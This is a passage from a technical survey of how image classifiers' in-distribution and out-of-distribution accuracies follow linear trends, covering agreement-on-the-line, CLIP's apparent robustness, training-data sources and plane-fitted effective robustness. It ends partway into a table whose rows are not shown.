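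The failure comes from the cluttered and dark pictures. Let a be the share of ID pictures that only B and C get right, and b the share that only C gets right. Let a′ and b′ be the same shares after the shift. For three perfectly ordered models, B's vertical distance from the line through A and C is |a′b − ab′|/(a + b). The distance is zero if both shares change by the same factor, as they do under the even shift. Under the uneven shift, one share doubles and the other almost disappears.

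A small distribution shift alone doesn't guarantee that models fall on a line either. Mania and Sra construct an example with three models whose errors are independent and whose ID accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%. They choose a shift no larger, by their definition, than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. The OOD accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If the models had been perfectly ordered, it could have been at most 5.5 points off the line.

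That limit comes from a bound on the distance r of the middle model. For perfectly ordered models with ID accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, r is at most

((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) · 2(μ₃ − μ₂)(μ₂ − μ₁)/(μ₃ − μ₁),

plus a small allowance for ν₁ and ν₂. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra estimate that δ₁ is 0.31, δ₂ is 0.38, ν₁ is 0.005 and ν₂ is 0.008. The main term is then 3.5 points for models at 60%, 70% and 80%, and the allowance adds 2 points. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, their numerical limit rises to 8.4 points, or 4.2 if the line passes midway between the middle model and the line through the others.

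These guarantees allow much more deviation from a line than the plots show. On probit axes, the largest distance from the fitted ImageNetV2 line was only 1 point. The two conditions explain why the models roughly follow a line, but they allow deviations of 4 points, so they can't rule out the gains of 1 or 2 points that count as effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Mania and Sra also found that two joined straight segments fitted the raw accuracies almost as well as the probit line (R-squared of 0.997 compared with 0.998), so the probit scale may have no special connection with the cause of the trend.

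The closeness condition depends on the sampled models as well as the two datasets, because the models determine which patterns it covers. Recht and colleagues had supplied 67 ImageNet models, and Mania and Sra left out one, an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Including it would have made ImageNet and ImageNetV2 look far apart by their definition. It added 12,870 patterns to the comparison, of which 666 fell outside the estimated limits. The model still lay close to the line, so the conditions, though sufficient for an approximate line, are apparently stricter than necessary.

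The same is true of CIFAR-10. Its line is one of the most precise, but covering every pattern for CIFAR-10.1 requires δ₂ = 1.7, which gives a poor guarantee. Mania and Sra point out that only patterns found in at most 3% of the original pictures need such a large value, and that their argument can still hold despite some violations.

A new model can leave the line by making different mistakes from the others, or by correctly classifying kinds of pictures that are much more common after the shift. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, did unusually well on ImageNetV2. Mania and Sra guess that this is because it makes different mistakes from other models, but they did not test this.

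### Independence from the direction of the shift

Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues does not require models to make the same mistakes. It covers shifts that multiply the class mean by α and the standard deviation σ by γ, then add a displacement of length β in a random direction Δ. A linear classifier is very likely to fall near a line with slope α/γ, with an error of order 1/√d for d features, provided that its weights θ do not depend on Δ. The importance of that independence is easier to see from the exact deviation,

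Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = (β/γσ) cos(θ, Δ),

where cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the displacement. For weights fixed beforehand, the cosine is almost always close to zero.

In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, β/γσ was about 16, so a cosine of 0.06 shifts a classifier's OOD accuracy by about one probit unit. With their slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should have about 82% OOD accuracy. A cosine of 0.06 would raise that to about 97%, and a cosine of −0.06 would lower it to about 46%.

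Training on other data can produce such a cosine. For example, if a pretraining set contains pictures from many hospitals, the model's weights may reflect how staining varies between them, including at the hospital that supplies the OOD pictures. The weights are then no longer independent of Δ, and Miller and colleagues note that the model could lie above the line formed by models without pretraining. The theorem does not guarantee an improvement, since the pretraining data may contain no information about this shift.

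An adversary can also violate the same condition by choosing Δ after seeing the weights. The cosine can then be as low as −1, and classifiers with equal ID accuracy can have very different OOD accuracies. ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, is a rough natural counterpart.

The classifiers need not be independent. Requiring the theorem's bound to hold for a thousand classifiers at once raises the 95% limit in the simulation only from about 0.14 to 0.23 probit units. But if the classifiers have nearly the same weights, they also have nearly the same cosines and deviate by nearly the same amount. Near-copies would therefore form a tight line even under a displacement chosen to harm them, though the line would be lower than the theorem predicts. Little scatter among similar models is thus weak evidence that a different model would fall on the same line.

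Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the predicted trend in the simulation, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers. Photographs do not follow this simple distribution, and the covariance-matched noise experiment is the closest Miller and colleagues came to testing the theory on real pictures. For a given shift, their theorem and Mania and Sra's result both give conditions that the models must meet for a line to appear, but neither shows that every useful model will fall on that line.

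### Agreement can follow the same line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the OOD agreement of pairs of neural networks against their ID agreement on the probit scale. When the accuracies of individual models followed a line, the agreements of pairs usually followed nearly the same line. Most of the networks came from the collection by Miller and colleagues. The table gives some of the results.

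| Shifted test data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R-squared, accuracy | R-squared, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

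Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher with unlabelled OOD pictures can fit the agreement line, check how closely the points follow it, and use its slope and intercept to estimate OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. A refined version of this method had a mean absolute error of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2 and 5.5 on the hospital data.

To test whether the slopes differed, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each dataset pair. Among the shifts with strong correlations, the 95% interval for the difference in slopes excluded zero only for CIFAR-10.2. These intervals measure variation only within the existing collection of models, so we can't use them to infer what would happen with a new kind of model.

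The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks. Linear models, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same accuracy line as the networks under artificial fog, but the agreement between models of each kind followed a different line. The match doesn't require separate training runs. Checkpoints from a single ResNet run gave an agreement line that matched the accuracy line, although they gave somewhat worse estimates of OOD accuracy than independently trained models did.

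The method requires models that disagree more often on the shifted pictures than on the ID ones. Suppose several models score 90% ID and 80% OOD, but are so similar that any two agree on 99% of each test set. Because their agreement doesn't drop, an estimate based on it would put OOD accuracy at about 90%, which could mislead anyone who uses agreement to check robustness.

This is a practical problem for fine-tuned models, since many copies can start from the same pretrained weights and change little. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested which source of randomness makes the copies diverse enough. In their main image experiments, they kept the features from one CLIP model fixed and trained only the linear head, the final layer that turns features into labels. They varied one source at a time, either the head's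 random starting weights, the order of the training data, or the 10% subset of the data that each copy saw. They also varied the length of training to get a range of accuracies.

All three kinds of variation gave strong linear trends in both accuracy and agreement on most of the image shifts, but the two lines matched only when the copies started with different random head weights. With different data orders or subsets, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal because the copies agreed almost as often on the shifted images as on the familiar ones. Models can therefore show a strong linear trend in accuracy even when they are too alike for this method to work.

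The choice had a large effect on the estimates of OOD accuracy. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the mean absolute percentage error was 14.6% with random heads, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets. Even 14.6% is a large error, so using random heads does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

Random heads also worked best when Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, though the differences were smaller. On a question-answering test built from Amazon reviews, the errors were 6.3% with random heads, 10.3% with different data orders and 16.2% with different subsets. The source of randomness mattered much less for networks trained from scratch over many passes through the data.

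They give no theory of why the starting weights matter so much. One plausible reason is that brief training leaves parts of the head close to their random starting values wherever the ID data do little to constrain them. Copies with different starting weights could then agree on ID images but differ on shifted images that depend on those parts. If the copies shared starting weights and differed only in data order or subset, those parts would stay nearly the same in every copy.

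Using several pretrained models also adds diversity, but the models may then no longer follow a single accuracy line. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families did follow one accuracy line and a matching agreement line. They suspect that the models' pretraining texts were fairly similar, and note that image models pretrained on different data can follow different accuracy trends. When they compared pretrained models zero-shot, agreement did not reliably predict OOD performance.

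## Adding models pretrained on other data

Most of the models discussed so far learned only from ID training data. Pretraining on another dataset makes little difference to the line under some shifts and a large difference under others, so the shift alone does not determine the line.

### Fine-tuned and zero-shot models

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared them with models trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite data, pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy, and the fine-tuned networks stayed on the existing line. On the wildlife-camera data, a similar procedure gave a different relationship between the two accuracies, so Miller and colleagues fitted the two lines listed in the earlier table. The fit for models trained from scratch is loose (R-squared of 0.536, versus 0.881 for pretrained models), so the distance between the lines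 is rather uncertain.

On the wildlife data, the relationship also changed with the weight penalty used in fine-tuning. Changing this penalty had not moved ResNets off the line on CIFAR-10. A training setting that seems not to affect the relationship for models trained from scratch may therefore affect it for pretrained models on another dataset.

Miller and colleagues suggest that camera angle may explain why pretraining moved the line for the animal photographs but not for the satellite pictures. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help a network recognize animals photographed by a camera in a new place. Satellite pictures are all taken from directly above, so pretraining on varied angles would be less useful for them. They did not test this conjecture.

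Zero-shot models depart from the line even on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues tested zero-shot formed their own line, closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. One reason may be that models trained on CIFAR-10 learn patterns that help only on CIFAR-10, which gives them an advantage on the ID test set that zero-shot models lack. Zero-shot models are still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that CIFAR-10.2's images are also harder for current methods.

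Two CLIP models were slightly above the line for models trained from scratch, but below the zero-shot ImageNet models. CLIP was trained on far more data than the ImageNet models, so the amount of pretraining data doesn't determine how far a model rises above the line. Miller and colleagues also used the task's own data to train only a final layer on top of CLIP's features. The resulting models were generally closer to the line than the zero-shot models.

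### Which models set the baseline

If pretrained models can form a separate line, anyone measuring effective robustness has to decide whether to include them in the baseline. Taori and colleagues left them out and used only the standard models described earlier. The table shows the effective robustness on ImageNetV2 of four models or groups of models trained on more data.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (points) |
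|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram pictures | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million pictures collected by Google (JFT-300M) | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 |

The largest gain came from more ImageNet pictures, not from the billion Instagram pictures. The last two models used the same extra dataset, but only one of them gained. They have different architectures and were trained differently, with the EfficientNet learning partly from labels that another network had produced. Extra data was therefore not enough to lift a model above the line, and the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the training method.

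The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of up to 29.1 points for models trained on extra data, though again not for all of them. Changes in training method also moved some models far from the baseline. One network trained on adversarial examples reached 22.7 points, and a combination of two methods for distorting the training pictures reached 11.2.

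Including the pretrained models in the baseline would have hidden part of their gain. Suppose three models trained from scratch have ID accuracies of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the probit scale, and three pretrained models have 1, 1.5 and 2. Each group lies exactly on a line of slope 0.8, but the intercept is −0.5 for the models trained from scratch and 0 for the pretrained ones. A single line fitted to all six models has a slope of 1.1 and an R-squared of 0.95.

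The pooled line has the wrong slope for both groups, even though it looks like a good fit. It suggests that better models lose less accuracy under the shift, but within each group they lose more. At an ID accuracy of 84.1%, the pretrained model has an OOD accuracy of 78.8% and the model trained from scratch has 61.8%. The pretrained model's effective robustness is therefore 17 points when measured against the models trained from scratch, but only 8 against the pooled line. The pooled line also gives the model trained from scratch an effective robustness of −9 points.

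### The robustness claim for CLIP

CLIP models, which Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), departed furthest from the ImageNet line. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training uses a contrastive loss, which makes the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares it with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match.

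Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP models with existing ImageNet models on natural distribution shifts. All the CLIP models had much higher effective robustness, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under these shifts shrank by up to 75%. They expected something like this, because a model that has not trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns found only there.

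The claimed robustness gains are for natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms them on seven such shifts, but reports that CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models on the benchmark's other tests. On ImageNetV2, the CLIP models had positive effective robustness but no better relative robustness than the standard models, meaning that they lost less accuracy under the shift but were no more accurate on the shifted images.

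CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the captions used in training, the phrases used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out training set size using only the earlier results for random subsets of the training data. This evidence is weaker than the rest because those experiments used at most the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million images, while CLIP's training set has 400 million.

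To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed a set of pictures with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. For 94% of these pictures, the text contained the name of the class. They then trained a CLIP model on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the pictures and labels.

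The caption-trained model and the ordinary classifier roughly followed the same lines under most of the shifts, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but added no effective robustness, so captions alone were not enough. However, the best caption-trained model scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary classifier, so the comparison depends on the line adjusting fairly for a large difference in accuracy.

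Next, Fang and colleagues switched to different pictures and removed most of the language from training. The pictures came from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They started with a network pretrained on the pictures alone by SimCLR, which learns to match differently distorted copies of the same picture. To obtain class labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept a picture only if exactly one class matched. This left 1.7 million labelled pictures, which they used to fine-tune the network as an ordinary classifier.

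The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had similar effective robustness and lay above the line for ImageNet models, although the classifier had no language network. This is the most convincing of the experiments because effective robustness hardly changed despite a large change in method.

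The contrastive loss did not account for the gains either. Fang and colleagues tested models pretrained contrastively on ImageNet images, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness. Contrastive pretraining on YFCC images had been followed by a large gain, so the images seem to explain the difference.

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the phrases used at test time, with different templates and class names. Some increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, like the half-random classifier described earlier.

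Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and they call the web pictures more diverse. Their experiments support the claim about the training distribution better than the one about diversity, because the team replaced one collection of pictures with another and did not vary diversity alone. YFCC and the captioned part of ImageNet both come from Flickr, so something about how people selected the pictures must matter, and diversity is only one possibility.

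*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same division across a wider range of training sets. CLIP models pretrained on YFCC-15M and several other web collections were robust to the ImageNet shifts, but those pretrained on captioned ImageNet images were not.

### Different web datasets and their mixtures

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six web datasets, each with 5 to 15 million captioned pictures: Flickr pictures (YFCC), pictures from crawled web pages (LAION), pictures with their web-page descriptions (Conceptual Captions), Reddit posts (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT) and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on each dataset, varying the number of pictures and the training settings to obtain a line for each dataset.

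On ImageNetV2, models pretrained on all six sources fell on the same line. On the other shifts the lines differed, and no source was always best. Shutterstock gave the highest OOD accuracy on sketches, while RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest. Even CLIP models alone can therefore follow one line under one shift and several under another.

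Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the resulting line fell between the lines for 15 million pictures from either source alone. As the proportions changed, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pictures gave nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture. This supports the view that dataset size does not cause the differences between lines at this scale, which is well above ImageNet's but far below the 400 million pictures used for CLIP.

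Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, gave predictions that fell on the same line as a model trained on an equal mixture of both sources. A researcher could use this to estimate the effect of adding a source without training a new model on all the data.

The results on mixtures are some evidence against the idea that more diverse training data makes models more robust. A mixture of YFCC and LAION is in an obvious sense more diverse than LAION alone. But on the shifts where the two sources differed in robustness, models trained on the mixture were less robust than models trained on the better source alone.

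Nguyen and colleagues also give a simple theory in which the training data determine the slope of the line. There are two classes, +1 and −1, with class means in opposite directions. The direction of the mean is θ in the training data, θ₁ in the ID test data and θ₂ in the OOD test data. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the size of the mean relative to the noise in the two test sets. A trained linear classifier has weights equal to θ plus a random error. With many features, its probit accuracies lie close to a line through the origin with slope

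ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

The amount of data and the training algorithm affect only the size of the random error. A larger error reduces both probit accuracies by the same factor, which cancels in the slope, so models trained on the same source stay on one line. In the theorem by Miller and colleagues, the classifier was independent of the shift, and the slope did not depend on the training data. Here the slope depends on the training data through θ, so a new source can produce a new line even though both test sets stay the same.

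For example, suppose ρ₂/ρ₁ is 0.9. One source has a cosine of 0.9 with the ID test data and 0.6 with the OOD data, which gives a slope of 0.6. Another has a cosine of 0.7 with both, which gives a slope of 0.9. At an ID accuracy of 84.1%, models from the first source reach 72.6% OOD accuracy and models from the second reach 81.6%. The second source produces more robust models, although it resembles the ID data less and may need more images to reach the same ID accuracy.

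The theory also explains the intermediate lines. The mean of a mixture is a weighted average of the sources' means, so the numerator and denominator of the slope are weighted averages too. If the two sources in the example have means of equal length and contribute equally, the slope is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.7), or 0.73. The theory correctly predicts that changing the source of the data has a different effect from changing the amount, even though real networks are not linear classifiers with random errors of this kind.

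### Robustness with fewer pictures

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, asked whether a model needs hundreds of millions of images to match CLIP. They restricted the task to 100 ImageNet classes and assembled a training set called JANuS from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. A ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier on 2.4 million of these images was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million.

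They measure robustness by average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, not by distance from a line. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 classifiers on the 100 classes.

| Training data | Approximate number of pictures | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
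| JANuS without YFCC | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Full ImageNet (about 21,000 classes), then 1,000 classes | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

When both were trained on 1.2 million images, the JANuS model was 4.8 points less accurate than the ImageNet model on the ID test set but 15 points more accurate on the shifted test sets. A line fitted to the ImageNet models would badly underestimate the JANuS model's OOD accuracy. As the last row shows, training on ten times as many ImageNet images improved OOD accuracy much less than changing the data source.

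The comparison with CLIP is slightly less striking than the difference in dataset size makes it seem. JANuS contains about 24,000 pictures for each class in the test, whereas CLIP's 400 million pictures cover the wide range of subjects people post on the web. Feuer and colleagues show that a model can reach this level of robustness on a chosen set of classes with a modest amount of data, but not that 2.4 million pictures can replace CLIP's training set for other tasks.

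They also dispute the view that only data matter. They write that, even with the pretraining data held fixed, the linear trend no longer holds for all shifts and all models, because some recent architectures are unusually robust. Much of their evidence is higher average OOD accuracy, which a network with higher in-distribution accuracy would have even if it stayed on the line.

Some of their results do allow a rough check. They trained a ResNet-50 and three vision transformers on the same 120,000 pictures. On the probit scale, a line through the ResNet and the plain transformer predicts the score of the second transformer, DeiT, almost exactly. It predicts an average OOD accuracy of 34% for the third, GC-ViT, but GC-ViT scored 39.5%. Its largest gains over DeiT were on sketches and renditions. Four models are far too few to establish an exception, but the result is a reason to test new architectures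 under large changes of style, because the evidence that architecture doesn't matter comes largely from milder shifts.

### Whether the training pictures resemble the test pictures

Sketches are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but that label is misleading for a model trained on web pictures if those pictures included many sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the narrowest version of this idea. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. To correct for this, they measured how close each test sketch was to its nearest ImageNet training image, removed every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that, and trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

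Removing 8.3 million pictures that were very similar to the test images from a training collection of about 200 million lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy, so the model still had an advantage of about 31 points. The removed pictures accounted for only about 5 points of the original advantage.

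The correction still left many sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, the correction removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats and houses, from which a model can learn what sketches are like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, using a classifier to separate natural pictures from renditions such as sketches. By a conservative count, at least 6.4% of the pictures in one of the corrected collections from 2023 (about 12 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in the ImageNet training set.

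They then built LAION-Natural, which contains 57 million pictures that the classifier identified as natural with high confidence. They also removed pictures of the wrong type from the test sets. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural did noticeably worse on renditions, and they conclude that much of CLIP's earlier success on renditions came from having seen them in training. They set the filter to be right about 98% of the time, so LAION-Natural may still contain about a million pictures of other kinds. If some of these are renditions, the experiment may underestimate the effect.

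The two results are compatible. CLIP's accuracy depends on having seen pictures in the same style as the test pictures, but not much on having seen near-copies of them. For sketches and renditions, a good part of CLIP's distance from the ImageNet line is therefore due to the shift being smaller for CLIP.

This explanation works less well for other test sets. In the 2023 experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference between LAION and ImageNet in how closely their pictures resembled those in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Removing the most similar pictures changed accuracy on them by less than 1% of its value. CLIP's gains on these sets must have another cause, or depend on a kind of resemblance their measure does not capture.

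### Pooled and within-group trends

These experiments show that a pooled trend can depend heavily on the sampled models' training data. Fang et al. and Nguyen et al. kept the test sets fixed, changed the training images and obtained different lines. For these dataset pairs, a plot of ImageNet models shows only how the shift affects ImageNet models, no matter how many it includes.

The lines within each group are still evidence that the shift has a regular effect. If OOD accuracy depended on accidental details of each model, models trained on the same pictures would scatter, and the lines for mixtures of datasets would not fall between the lines for their sources. But Nguyen and colleagues used a single image network, so their results provide little evidence about whether models with very different designs would also share a line. The groups are also not fully independent. The creators of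 LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard pictures that matched their captions poorly, so CLIP partly determined the training data for models trained on LAION.

A group of models can also lie above the ImageNet line because its ID accuracy is low, even if it is no better on the shifted pictures. In an example from 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model on about 200 million LAION pictures and another on the same pictures plus most of the ImageNet training set, which made up 0.6% of the total.

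| Test set | LAION only | LAION and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.2% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| ObjectNet | 44.8% | 44.0% |

The ImageNet pictures raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNetV2, but hardly changed it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The second model has lower effective robustness on those two sets because the baseline rises with ImageNet accuracy.

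Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet may have a partly similar effect. *Interpreting CLIP* reports that fine-tuning lowers robustness but leaves a significant advantage over models trained only on ImageNet. A fall in effective robustness after fine-tuning could mean that the model has become worse on shifted images, or only that it has become better on ImageNet, so the two accuracies need to be reported separately. CLIP's advantage also depends on using ImageNet accuracy for the horizontal axis, and can even reverse when a different test set is used instead.

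## Choosing the reference test set when training data differ

When ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis of a plot, ImageNet serves as the in-distribution test set for every model, including models that never trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested how much this choice matters. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr pictures, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. Some of the ImageNet models were also CLIP models, trained with artificial captions such as "A photo of a dog".

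When Shi and colleagues plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models, except at very low accuracies. They then replaced ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis with accuracy on a test set of held-out YFCC pictures, and the ImageNet models' line was mostly on top. Each model's ImageNetV2 accuracy was the same in both plots, so which group looked more robust depended only on the choice of reference test.

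The same thing happened when they compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet models did better on CIFAR-10.2 than CIFAR-10 models with the same CIFAR-10 accuracy, but worse than CIFAR-10 models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Why a mismatch looks like robustness

Models usually do best on pictures from the source they trained on, partly because those pictures are more similar to their training pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) found that 2.67% of ImageNet's test pictures have near-duplicates in its training set, while only 0.14% have near-duplicates in LAION. A model trained on another source lacks this advantage, so the baseline line underestimates its OOD accuracy.

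An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two models have the same general ability and the same accuracy on the shifted pictures, but each gains 0.5 on the logit scale when tested on data from its own training source. The table gives logits, with accuracies in brackets.

| Training data | ImageNet test | YFCC test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.5 (81.8%) | 1.0 (73.1%) | 0.5 (62.2%) |
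| YFCC | 1.0 (73.1%) | 1.5 (81.8%) | 0.5 (62.2%) |

Suppose these differences are the same for stronger and weaker models. Then the ImageNet models lie on a line where the logit of shifted accuracy is 1.0 below the logit of ImageNet accuracy. For the YFCC model, this line predicts a shifted logit of 0, or 50% accuracy. The model exceeds that prediction by 12.2 points, which is its effective robustness. If we instead plot accuracy on the YFCC test on the horizontal axis and fit the baseline to the YFCC models, the ImageNet model gets the same 12.2 points.

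Using both reference tests removes the contradiction. In this example, subtracting 0.75 from the average of the two ID logits gives the correct shifted logit for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

### Fitting a plane

Shi and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for comparing models from two training sources:

1. Build an ID test set for each source and keep its pictures out of training.
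2. Train models on each source and on mixtures of the two, using different amounts of data, so that the two ID accuracies vary separately.
3. Fit a plane by ordinary least squares: logit(acc_OOD) = w₁ logit(acc₁) + w₂ logit(acc₂) + b, where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the two ID test sets.
4. Convert each prediction back to an accuracy and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy. The remainder is the model's effective robustness.

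For the smaller training sets, they drew random samples of 5% to 50% of a dataset. For the mixtures, they combined a fraction λ of one dataset with a fraction 1 − λ of the other. They restricted every comparison to classes found in all the test sets, so their accuracies can't be compared with published scores on the full test sets.

They fitted one plane to 103 models trained on ImageNet, YFCC or both, and another to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both. The table compares each plane with a line that uses only ImageNet accuracy. The error is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

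| Sources | Shifted test set | R-squared, line | R-squared, plane | Error, line | Error, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNetV2 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNet-R | 0.879 | 0.965 | 2.55 | 1.30 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.928 | 0.945 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| ImageNet, YFCC | ObjectNet | 0.903 | 0.936 | 2.60 | 1.98 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
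| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.23 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet, LAION | ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.88 | 2.38 |

The largest improvements are for LAION models on sketches and other renditions. On ObjectNet, the plane is only slightly better than the line.

Averaged over the four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of LAION models fell from 5.96 points with the line to about 0 with the plane. For YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all the models together, so the figures for the line are smaller than they would be against ImageNet models alone. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models averaged −5.05 points with the line, which left a gap of about 11 points between the two groups that the second reference test removed.

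Errors in opposite directions can average to zero. LAION models were 1.10 points below the plane's prediction on sketches and 1.77 points above it on ObjectNet. These errors are still much smaller than the models' deviations from the line, which were 8.71 and 4.24 points.

The procedure also accounts for most of the ImageNet models' earlier departure from the CIFAR-10 trend. When Shi and colleagues added ImageNet accuracy as a second predictor, these models' average effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.91 to 0.56 points.

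### Predicting models outside the fit

Adding a predictor to a least-squares fit can't lower R-squared on the models used for the fit, so some improvement was guaranteed. But chance doesn't plausibly explain the largest improvement, because with 107 models, adding a column of random numbers would raise an R-squared of 0.216 by less than 0.01 on average.

But LAION accuracy might help mainly by separating the models trained on LAION from the rest. If the two groups follow parallel lines, a yes-or-no variable for the training source would improve the fit just as well, without explaining why the lines are apart.

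Models trained on mixtures provide a somewhat harder test, since they belong to neither group. Shi and colleagues refitted the LAION plane without its 56 mixed-data models and used it to predict those models' accuracies. Excluding them raised the average error from 1.19 to 1.56 points on ImageNet-R and from 1.47 to 2.91 points on ObjectNet. The plane works reasonably well for mixtures, although they lie between the models used to fit it.

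Models made by other teams are a better check. The table shows average effective robustness over the four shifted test sets, in percentage points, for these models and for models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned. No model in either group was used in the fit.

| Model | Pretraining data | From the line | From the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
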